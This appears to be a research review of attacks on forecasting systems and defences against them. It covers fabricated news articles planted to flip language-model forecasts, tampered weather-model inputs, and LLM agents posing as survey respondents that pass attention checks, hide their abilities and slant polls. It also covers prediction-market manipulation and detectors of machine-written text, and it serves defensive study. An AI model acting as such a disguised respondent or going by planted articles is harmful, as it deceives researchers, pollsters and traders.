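The allow-list admitted only the archive's 2,000 most frequent publishers and did not reduce accuracy on clean news. It fails if the only evidence of the publisher is a name supplied with the article, so an operator has to confirm where the article came from, for example through a feed that the publisher signs.

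When no articles were planted, forecasting from each article separately improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because this model became overconfident in "yes" when it read many articles together. One false article has little effect on the median forecast, but false articles determine the median once they supply most of the forecasts, as happened when five of about seven forecasts came from planted articles.

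The perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts too easily. The planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news, and a threshold that discarded 5% of genuine news caught all the planted articles. When the generator wrote less predictable text, the filter caught only 31%. The filter would presumably also discard honest articles that newsrooms write with a language model.

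### Stronger forecasters

Lu and Zhang's forecasters were poor even before the attack. Only 15% of the questions resolved to "yes", so someone who answered 0.15 every time would have scored:

0.15 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.85 × (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.127

The calibrated forecaster scored 0.184 on clean news, compared with 0.074 for market prices (lower is better). The basic forecaster did better without any news (0.159) than with it (0.250). A program that treats almost any article on a subject as a reason to say "yes" may be unusually easy to fool, and one this weak is too weak to rely on. Operators can therefore learn little about a better system from the exact flip rates.

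Zhang and Stadie tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets and benchmarks. Giving a model one fabricated article reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that the article contradicted and 74% of such forecasts on the other questions. About 17% of the share-price forecasts reversed when the researchers simply ran the model again. Stronger models were no harder to mislead once they had read the article.

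In one example, a reconstruction of xAI's Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After it found a single invented report of a $2.5 billion fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall instead. A real fine of that size would have justified a lower forecast, but the system had no way to detect that this one was invented.

A fabricated article changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 64% of share-price forecasts, while a genuine article in the same position changed it in 22%. The fabricated articles reported dramatic events that bore directly on the question, whereas the genuine ones were news that the search had passed over, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models give more weight to false news. Equally dramatic genuine news might have had as much effect.

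An article can influence a real forecast only if the search also returns it. The next table shows how often each system's own searches returned the article, and how many opposing forecasts reversed.

| Questions | Single search: found / reversed | AIA Forecaster: found / reversed | Grok system: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
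| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The larger systems run many differently worded searches, which nearly always find the article. They also read more genuine news alongside it, which weakens its effect but usually doesn't cancel it. For share prices, the single-search forecaster's 33% reversal rate is mostly chance, since 20% of its forecasts reversed even when it hadn't found the article.

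These rates come from rebuilt systems that searched archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages. A planted article has far more competition on the open web, so the real rates could be lower. However, Lu and Zhang's search found most of their planted articles in a vastly larger archive, which suggests that small archives don't fully explain the rates. Plentiful genuine coverage can help. On questions about whether a price would reach a certain level, the single-search forecaster found the false article only 5% of the time, because many real price reports ranked above it. Chatbots show a similar pattern, citing propaganda mostly where reliable pages are scarce.

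### Why the models don't catch the false article

Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check events that happened after their training. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, they identified it 94% of the time, but a forecaster doesn't know how many passages are false.

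In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervising model noted in its written reasoning that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average forecast only when highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor intervened in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those interventions moved the forecast towards the false article.

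Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Before the attack, the single-search forecasters got the direction of the share price right 48% of the time. The false articles happened to point the wrong way on 87 questions and the right way on 96. Accuracy fell to 14.9% on the first group and rose to 86.0% on the second:

(87 × 14.9% + 96 × 86.0%) ÷ 183 ≈ 52%

The average barely changed, even though the forecasts now mostly repeated the attacker's guesses. A trader who relied on them would in effect be placing the attacker's bets. The effect was stronger on near-term questions. On ForecastBench, one article reversed 72% of opposing 7-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day ones, so short-term traders would have the most to lose, and they would also have the least time to check.

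### What better filtering costs

Zhang and Stadie also used the question about fabrication as a filter, removing any passage that the model judged false. Reversals fell from 74% to 23%, about the level of chance. But the filter also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine breaking stories, a serious problem for a program meant to react to news. It caught only 35% of articles that were genuine except for one altered fact, and those articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

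Their other defence was to divide the archive into eight parts, make one forecast from each and report the median. One article can affect only one part, and reversals fell from 82% to 14%. Four articles with different angles on the same invented event raised the rate to 38%.

Using both defences together kept reversals close to chance against four planted articles of either kind. With sixteen slightly altered articles, the reversal rate was 18%, compared with 9% by chance, though this was measured on only 42 questions. The combination needed 48 model calls per forecast and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. It also requires control of the archive, so a forecaster that searches the open web can use only the filter.

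### False announcements that moved prices

People planted false financial news before language models made forecasts. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake 2021 press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon raised its share price by 20%. An allow-list of established sources would probably have admitted both, because the Walmart release went out through GlobeNewswire, a commercial press-release service, and the Avon offer through EDGAR, the US regulator's filing system.

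No one appears to have publicly reported an attack of this kind on a language-model forecaster. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator would have noticed an attack only by looking at the evidence behind individual forecasts. The earlier cases show that people had a financial motive and could get false announcements into trusted channels.

### Forecasts that read numbers

Someone can also mislead a forecaster by altering its numerical inputs, such as temperatures, electricity demand or prices. Google's AI weather model, GenCast, predicts the weather from two recent states of a global grid. Weather services fill in the grid by combining readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a recent forecast, a process called data assimilation. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the readings.

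In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) searched for small changes to the grid that would produce a chosen false forecast. Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, a smaller share than one polar-orbiting satellite supplies, was enough to make GenCast predict extreme wind, rain or heat that wasn't coming. They also shifted the predicted path of 2005's Hurricane Katrina so that it appeared to miss New Orleans.

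Imgrund and colleagues required the changes to each variable, such as temperature, to average zero and stay within its normal variation. A check for readings that are too high overall would therefore find nothing. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, the detection rate stayed below 3.1%. They recommend delaying the large-scale use of forecasting models unless the operator can fully trust the data.

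Their attacker has much more knowledge and access than someone who publishes a false article. The attacker knows every detail of the model, which is plausible because developers publish many weather models. The attacker can also tamper with satellite data, which probably requires running a satellite or breaking into its systems. These changes are made to the finished grid, so readings from other instruments cannot correct the altered ones during assimilation. A test that fed in altered readings before assimilation would give a better idea of the practical risk.

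Stress tests that use only random noise can miss this weakness because they reveal little about how a model responds to deliberate tampering. The developers of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, added random noise to its starting conditions and found that the average forecast hardly changed. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) instead calculated changes designed to make a 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected at 120 hours, and concluded that weather models are not robust to arbitrary changes. The experiment didn't limit the changes to a realistic size, so a quality check might have caught some of them.

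There is less evidence about demand and price forecasts. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which develops a detector for energy forecasting, notes that researchers have studied attacks on forecasting models less than attacks on classifiers. It also warns that smoothing or compressing inputs to remove tampering often makes ordinary forecasts worse. An attacker can't know the future values the model is trying to predict, so *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the model's own forecast in their place. The attacker then only needs to push the new forecast away from the old one.

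### Checks on a live forecast

Lu and Zhang recommend an "audit layer" that checks for confirmation from independent sources, reports more uncertainty when sources disagree, and compares forecasts with those of a market or crowd. Zhang and Stadie advise operators to monitor the retrieved articles instead of the forecasts, because average accuracy barely changes under attack. Neither team tested these ideas as a complete system, but an operator can already run several simple checks.

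An operator first needs to know how much a forecast moves when nothing is wrong. Running the forecast several times on the same news measures its random variation. Adding neutral "placebo" articles to a private copy of the archive then shows how much extra coverage alone moves it. Five neutral articles raised the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster by 0.036 on average and those of the calibrated one by 0.070, so a change of that size would be no reason for alarm.

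A placebo can't reveal false articles that are already in the archive, so the operator should also plant a few invented articles in the private copy and see whether the other checks detect them. Both tests are worth repeating after any change to the model, instructions or filters. Dhawka and colleagues found that even successful builders tested their bots piecemeal and often added complexity that didn't help.

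**Leaving out one source at a time.** The operator reruns the forecast without each source and records the difference:

influence of a source = forecast with everything − forecast without that source

Suppose a forecast is 0.70 with all the news, 0.68 without one outlet, 0.71 without another and 0.30 without a third. The third outlet's influence is 0.40, far more than random variation would explain, so someone should check whether anyone else has confirmed its story.

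Leaving out single articles would probably have missed the Tether attack, because four similar articles would have remained each time. It is better to group articles from all sites by the event they report and leave out one group at a time. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.003 per single-search forecast and $0.26 per forecast from the rebuilt AIA system. Testing 20 groups would therefore be affordable for the simple forecaster, at about $0.06, compared with $5.20 for AIA. The same method could work for weather data, by rerunning a forecast with one satellite's data left out each time.

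A check for stories with a large influence on the forecast will also flag genuine exclusives, so it should send flagged stories to a person instead of deleting them automatically. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with only one source. This rule would have put the AIA supervisor's written doubts into effect, but it would also make the forecaster slower to respond to real news.

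The operator can also change the order of the articles. A forecast that depends heavily on their order isn't safe to use, whether or not anyone planted them. When Zhang and Stadie gave a model two contradictory made-up articles about Texas Instruments, it predicted a rise of 4.0% with the good news first and a fall of 6.5% with the bad news first. In a separate check of 614 forecasts based on contradictory articles, most of the explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction.

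**Comparison with a market or crowd.** Four of Lu and Zhang's examples show how useful an outside figure can be:

| Question | Market | Forecast before attack | Forecast after attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether insolvent in 2025 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 | No |
| China lifts its Bitcoin ban by 30 June | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Nice wins the 2025–26 French football league | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.85 | No |
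| Denis Villeneuve's next film is related to *Dune* | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Yes |

An alarm set at a gap of 0.5 would have caught all four attacks and not gone off before them. But these attacks caused some of the largest shifts in the study, and the same alarm would miss many attacks that move a forecast by 0.2. A tighter limit would constantly trigger false alarms for a forecaster as poor as the basic one, which gave an average probability of 0.49 to events that happened 15% of the time. An operator can choose a limit from the gaps on earlier questions. Someone using the forecaster to find mistakes in market prices will expect disagreement, and should treat a large gap as a reason to check the evidence before trading.

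The market price may reflect the same false story, as Litecoin's did in 2021, so the operator should compare the forecast with the price from just before the story appeared as well as the current one. Agreement with other forecasting bots is weaker confirmation, because bots built from the same template may all have read the same article.

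## Keeping polls and prediction markets usable when machines take part

An operator can compare a suspicious forecast with a poll or a market price, but strangers can influence those too. Automated agents make it much easier to pose as many different people in a poll, but they don't provide the money needed to influence a market.

### A program that passes as a respondent

Pollsters and social scientists buy many of their survey responses from online panels, companies that keep lists of people who take surveys for small payments. Panels have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to screen out careless respondents and simple scripts.

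Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested these checks with a synthetic respondent, an automated agent that answers a survey as if it were a person. OpenAI's o4-mini model chooses the answers, and the rest of the program reads the survey page and enters them. For each survey, the model receives an invented person's age, education, income, party and other details, along with its earlier answers so that it can stay consistent.

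Westwood had a program answer 20 attention checks from the academic literature as each of 300 invented people. The program failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. The published abstract, which the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints, also gives 6,000. The study's larger figure of 43,800 counts the evaluations in every experiment, and most of those evaluations did not involve attention checks.

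The program also concealed its abilities, declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. It was worse at hiding general knowledge, and identified 74.8% of state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high.

To save time, Westwood had the model produce its answers directly, without the part of the program that types and clicks. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the answers look right, not whether a panel's software would have detected odd typing.

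### How few answers change a poll

One added instruction made the program favour a chosen party. The Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election went from 38.3% to either 97.3% or 1.0%, depending on the party chosen. The invented people still reported about the same mix of parties, so an analyst who checked the sample's party balance would have found nothing wrong.

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people splits 51–49 and someone adds fake answers for the candidate who is behind:

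0.51 × 1,500 = 765  
0.49 × 1,500 = 735  
735 + 31 = 766

In a poll of 1,500 people with a two-point lead, 31 fake answers for the trailing side reverse the lead. They make up about 2% of the enlarged sample (31 ÷ 1,531). In general, the attacker needs slightly more fake answers than the sample size multiplied by the lead. If the pollster stops at 1,500 answers, so that each fake answer takes a real person's place, 30 are enough.

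Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

Reversing a small lead is less impressive because sampling error often does the same. If a candidate truly leads by 2 points, an honest random sample of 1,500 will show the other candidate ahead about 22% of the time. Planted answers do more harm in averages of several polls, because averaging reduces random error but leaves a consistent bias in place. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls in which an attacker made a narrow lead look like a tie by adding fewer than 30 answers to each of five polls. Thirty answers shift the lead in one poll by about 2 points, so adding them to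 five polls shifts the ten-poll average by about 1 point. The average's random error is only about 0.8 points (one standard error).

These sums leave out the weights that pollsters give to different groups. A fake answer with a weight of 2 counts twice, so pollsters have a good reason to cap the weights and to inspect the most heavily weighted answers first.

Agents run only to collect the participation fee can also bias a poll. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's program chose the Democratic candidate 56.3% of the time and the Republican 38.3%, a gap of 18 points. If real respondents favoured the Republican by 2 points, such agents would cancel that lead once they made up 10% of the sample (0.90 × 2 = 0.10 × 18). Weighting by party would correct only part of this bias, because the invented respondents were already fairly balanced, at 30% Democrats and 27% Republicans.

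Bots can also distort survey experiments. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy, this time with a program answering the questions. The program guessed the study's purpose in more than 84% of trials and produced an effect about 22 percentage points larger than the original. A researcher would probably welcome that result and have no reason to look for bots.

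### The dispute over real panels

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood conflates three risks: a person asking a chatbot for help with some answers, a person giving an agent a survey link to complete, and agents holding panel accounts themselves, receiving invitations and answering survey after survey with nobody involved. Westwood demonstrated an agent completing a survey. An attack on a well-run panel would require agents to maintain accounts with believable histories while the panel compares devices and looks for odd patterns across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues say that none of the work they criticise tests whether agents can do this.

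I think they are right about the gap, and Westwood partly concedes it. He notes that an attacker would need to create accounts and then have the panel select them for the poll. How hard that is depends on how the panel hands out surveys. Bradley (2026), the chief executive of the panel company Prolific, says its network has more than 200,000 people. If a panel of that size invited its members at random, an attacker would need about 4,000 accounts to get 31 of them into the poll. If members could choose their own surveys, a few dozen accounts might be enough.

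Rothschild and colleagues dispute the rate of AI use that Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported in a later letter, which used typing speed and pasting to detect AI on one platform. They think that rate mostly reflects people getting help from a chatbot, though they don't offer their own estimate of how many answers come from machines. They also see no sign that the letter used any established method for reducing such help, so a researcher with routine quality controls would probably see less of it.

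Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair. He published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that enter them into a live survey. Other researchers can check the 99.8% figure, but they can't test his complete agent against a panel's defences.

The authors submitted the reply in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study. The journal rejected the reply in May, and the authors posted it unchanged. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, which sells the kind of panel the reply defends, and Rothschild used to advise the company. The distinction between the three risks is still valid regardless of who makes it.

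Chatbot help seems to be common. Westwood cites a survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Asking people not to use AI can reduce its use, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Chatbot help is a milder problem for pollsters than agents are, because someone who gets help with a written answer may still choose a candidate without it.

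### Rates measured on panels

Two studies from 2026 measured machine answers on real panels and reached quite different figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Gordon and funded by Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Prolific's own detector, which examines the browser session, flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

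Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a pilot test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few trials, the true rate of either error could be as high as 2.4%. The agents' surveys also came from only five agents, although Prolific had built one of them to avoid detection.

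The flagged answers were poor, while three chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts, which is plausible, but a detector that caught crude bots and missed good ones would produce the same pattern. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific hasn't let them test the detector.

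Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests that other researchers can inspect. They also gave the survey in person to 211 people, so they knew how often real people fail. Of 12 tests, five separated people from agents well:

- a check for unusual typing or pasting
- a set of questions that few people could answer
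- two instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see
- reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for detecting bots

The table shows how many respondents failed the tests. The last column adjusts for the in-person failure rate of 2.4%, using (failure rate − 2.4%) ÷ 97.6% and assuming that the tests caught every machine answer.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | After subtracting false alarms |
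|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

Because the samples are small, Prolific's 6.0% isn't statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, and Verasight's true failure rate could be from about 5% to 15%. But the rates for Qualtrics and MTurk are clearly higher than Prolific's.

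The two studies' results may differ mainly because they count different things. Prolific's detector looks for software operating the browser. The tests used by Zhang and colleagues may also catch a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, or who copies a question into a chatbot along with the invisible instruction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that online participants may have failed the tests by looking things up or pasting text. If so, the table shows roughly how many answers people didn't produce unaided, and the share from agents working alone is lower.

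Because 2.4% of real people fail in person, a small attack would be hard to notice from a poll's overall failure rate. For example, an attack that adds 31 answers to a poll of 1,500 makes up only 2% of the sample. The pollster therefore has to remove the individual answers that failed and see whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a question about whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people in person. Without the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference between the two groups could have been chance.

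### How well panel defences work

Some pollsters send invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. Westwood thinks such polls are probably immune to automated agents. An invited person could still give the survey to an agent, but an outsider couldn't add thousands of accounts. No published study appears to have measured machine answers on a panel recruited this way.

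Surveys that anyone with the link can take are at the other extreme. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

**Identity checks.** CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie from everyone who joins its Connect panel. Verasight requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier and compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, according to Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). These checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they only establish who opened an account, and another person or an agent may be answering the surveys.

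Connect and Verasight had failure rates of 10.8% and 8.6%, far below MTurk's. The panels also differ in pay, recruitment and other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to identity checks. Verasight (2026) says independent studies found "near zero evidence" of AI agents in its data. That fits the Prolific-funded study well but is harder to reconcile with the 8.6% failure rate.

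The typing test has the best evidence behind it. It flagged every run of the three commercial agents working without human help and none of the 211 people. Other tests in the battery were of little use, either because agents passed them as easily as people did or because more than 16% of people failed them.

Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught the seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, but that agent did not attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Westwood's earlier estimate of about $0.05 per survey was for an agent that faced none of these typing checks.

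Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money. That should deter people who want the fee, but it would hardly deter someone who wants to change a poll. Thirty-one answers at $6.23 each cost about $193, so getting accounts and invitations would be harder than paying for the answers. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, add that the price of running agents is falling quickly, and that operators can learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to hide. Pollsters can change their tests often and keep some unpublished until the poll is over, then release them so that others can check the work.

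Verasight limits how many surveys each member can take. This reduces the profit from each fake account and forces an attacker to maintain more of them. No study seems to have measured the effect of this limit on its own.

Stricter checks also keep out real people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse biometric checks. A poll could then lose more accuracy by missing these people than it gains by excluding a few machines.

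Careless or dishonest people may still be the larger problem. In the Prolific-funded study, differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents. Bradley, whose company runs panels that recruit their own members, says that a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on such panels and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that people often fail attention checks, so a failed check is weak evidence of a bot. But careless answers mostly add noise, whereas a few dozen agents with the same instructions all push the result in one direction.

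### How a trade moves a price

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders who think the event has a 50% chance will pay up to about $0.50, so people read the price as a probability. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and then has to accept dearer ones, which raises the price. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, represent this as:

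new price = old price + λ × (net demand ÷ total orders)

Net demand is the volume of buy orders minus the volume of sell orders, and λ is the largest price change allowed in one step. If λ is 0.05 and buy orders make up 60% of the total volume, net demand is 20% of that volume and the price rises by 0.01.

Pushing the price away from the true probability normally costs money:

expected loss = contracts bought × (average price paid − true probability)

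If an event has a 50% chance, someone who buys a million contracts on it at an average of $0.60 should expect to lose $100,000. Keeping the price at $0.60 costs more, because anyone who thinks that is too high will keep selling.

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. Other traders can profit from the manipulator's losses, which gives people a reason to study the question and bet against the false price. Smart and colleagues cite experiments in which small markets resisted manipulation, but doubt that this protection holds when one trader can bet millions.

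### When a false price lasts

Smart and colleagues simulated markets with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money who always overvalued the contract. Let p be the true value, w the whale's valuation, m the market price and ρ (rho) the whale's share of all the money. The price settles where the whale's buying equals everyone else's selling:

(1 − ρ)(p − m) + ρ(w − m) = 0  
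m = p + ρ(w − p)

The whale therefore shifts the price by its share of the money multiplied by its valuation error. In the simulations, it needed about 40% of the money to have a meaningful effect, but it overvalued the contract by only $0.10, so that share moved the price by about $0.04. By the same formula, a whale that valued a 50% event at $0.90 would need only 10% of the money to move the price as much, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how safe a market is from someone determined to push the price a long way.

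A distortion lasts longer when other traders are slow to revise their beliefs. Herding, in which traders treat the price itself as evidence, can also prolong it. In simulations with a whale that held 30% of the money, small and moderate amounts of herding made little difference, but when traders relied entirely on the price, it swung back and forth and took longer to recover.

The simulated whale did increase the profits of well-informed traders, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But Smart and colleagues fixed the number of traders and their expertise at the start, so those profits couldn't attract anyone new. The two results are compatible. A manipulator may improve a market that informed people can join quickly but distort one where they can't, such as a market on an obscure question or an election market in its final hours before the vote.

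Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each trader's stake. PredictIt's limit was $3,500 per market as of 2025. Kalshi, a larger US exchange, announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. That year a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the bet may have reflected good information. Other traders can't tell from the price alone whether a large buyer is informed, mistaken or manipulating.

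A limit on stakes works only if the exchange can stop one person from opening several accounts. Suppose honest traders have $30,000 in a market priced at $0.50. By the formula above, a manipulator who values the contract at $0.90 needs a quarter of all the money, or $10,000, to raise the price to $0.60. With a limit of $3,500 per account, they would need three accounts. In a market with $30 million of honest money, the same shift takes $10 million. Someone who uses a market price to check a forecast should look at how much money is in the market. Trading volume is an imperfect guide to this because people can inflate it by trading with themselves.

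### Tampering with the source that settles a bet

A manipulator can avoid losing money on a bet, and even profit, by changing the information that determines who gets paid. In November 2025, someone edited the online map of Ukraine run by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media reported that the edit coincided with the settlement of a Polymarket bet that relied on the map. The institute removed the edit and confirmed that it had not approved it. The timing suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one.

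The people who interpret the source are another weak point. In March 2025, a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States resolved to "yes", although the two countries had not reached one. Polymarket leaves disputed results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but did not give refunds.

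Like the timed Wikipedia edits described earlier, the false map edit only had to last until someone read the page. An exchange can make this kind of manipulation harder if it waits a day or two before paying out, checks the page's history, and requires a second source that doesn't copy from the first. The delay ties up winners' money, but it gives the source's editors time to correct mistakes.

False settlements also damage forecasting data. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench take questions from prediction markets and may treat the recorded result as the truth. If a program correctly gives an event a 5% chance and the market wrongly settles as "yes", the program's Brier score on that question is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Training the program on that result would then teach it the false answer. Benchmark maintainers can reduce this risk by dropping disputed questions or checking them against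 another source.

### Bots on exchanges and in tournaments

Survey panels try to keep machines out, while Polymarket and Kalshi provide interfaces that let software place orders. This makes sense for a market because a thousand bots with $1 each have no more money to trade than one person with $1,000. The relevant rules govern how traders behave. For example, US law prohibits traders on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi from trading with themselves to create false activity, whether by hand or with software.

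Forecasting tournaments are closer to polls than to prediction markets. Participants usually risk points and prize money instead of their own cash, so someone who opens extra accounts has little to lose. As with repeated runs of one forecaster, publishing the median limits the damage from a few fake forecasts. Suppose 40 honest forecasts are spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.40 and an attacker adds ten forecasts of 0.95. The median and mean both start at 0.30, but the median rises only to about 0.33 while the mean rises to 0.43. The attacker would need 40 accounts, as many as there are honest forecasts, to push the median above every honest one.

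Organisers can give new accounts little weight until those accounts have a record of accurate forecasts. An attacker would then have to forecast well for months before each account became useful. Organisers can also require people to label their bots, and can then publish separate medians for people and bots. A sudden gap between the two medians would be a reason to check the individual forecasts.

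## Telling machine-written data from human data

A forecasting tournament can publish separate medians for people and bots only if participants label their bots honestly. Most text enters a data pool without a label, so the team running the pool has to judge from the words whether a machine wrote them. A correct judgement still doesn't show whether the text is false, or whether someone put it there to do harm. The table shows that these properties occur in many combinations, mostly with examples from earlier sections.

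| Text | Machine-written? | False? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's accurate product page, drafted with a chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Polymarket's entry about a presidential run that never happened | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| The planted Tether articles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A software intermediary", an answer meant to pass on a hidden attitude | Yes | No | Yes |
| The fake takeover offer for Avon in 2015 | Presumably not | Yes | Yes |
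| A reporter's honest mistake | No | Yes | No |

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for a link between machine writing and factual errors. They sampled newly published English websites for each of 33 months between 2022 and 2025 and paid people to check claims from them. Months with more machine-written text did not have significantly more false claims, although 75% of the US adults in their survey believed that errors were becoming more common. Fifty checkers covered five articles each, or fewer than eight articles a month, so the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. Dolezal and colleagues also think that most machine-written pages exist to make money and are not part of a coordinated campaign.

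### How detectors work

A detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. A looser threshold raises both rates.

Some detectors are classifiers trained on many labelled examples of human and machine writing. One is Pangram, a commercial detector whose developer also publishes a smaller open version. Other detectors look for low perplexity, as Lu and Zhang's filter did, because language models tend to pick likely words. But some people write predictably, and some subjects make any text hard to predict. Binoculars, an open detector, therefore divides a text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it has less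 effect on the ratio.

General-purpose models can now also detect machine-written text when given a written instruction. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, reviews and other writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that people had certainly written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the general-purpose models, which compete with its product, did about as well.

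Detection has improved quickly. Desai and colleagues asked each model who had written a text's prose and who had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time on a smaller sample, compared with 91% for the best model of late 2026.

### Where detectors go wrong

These error rates apply to clean English text. Web crawls also contain a lot of non-English text and untidy pages, which Desai and colleagues left out when measuring false positives because they couldn't be sure that people had written them.

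A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher on web pages than on the texts used to calibrate it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the open version of Pangram to a 1% false-positive rate on test texts, then ran it on web pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. On a random sample of 20,100 of these old pages, the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two, while the open version flagged 1,593.

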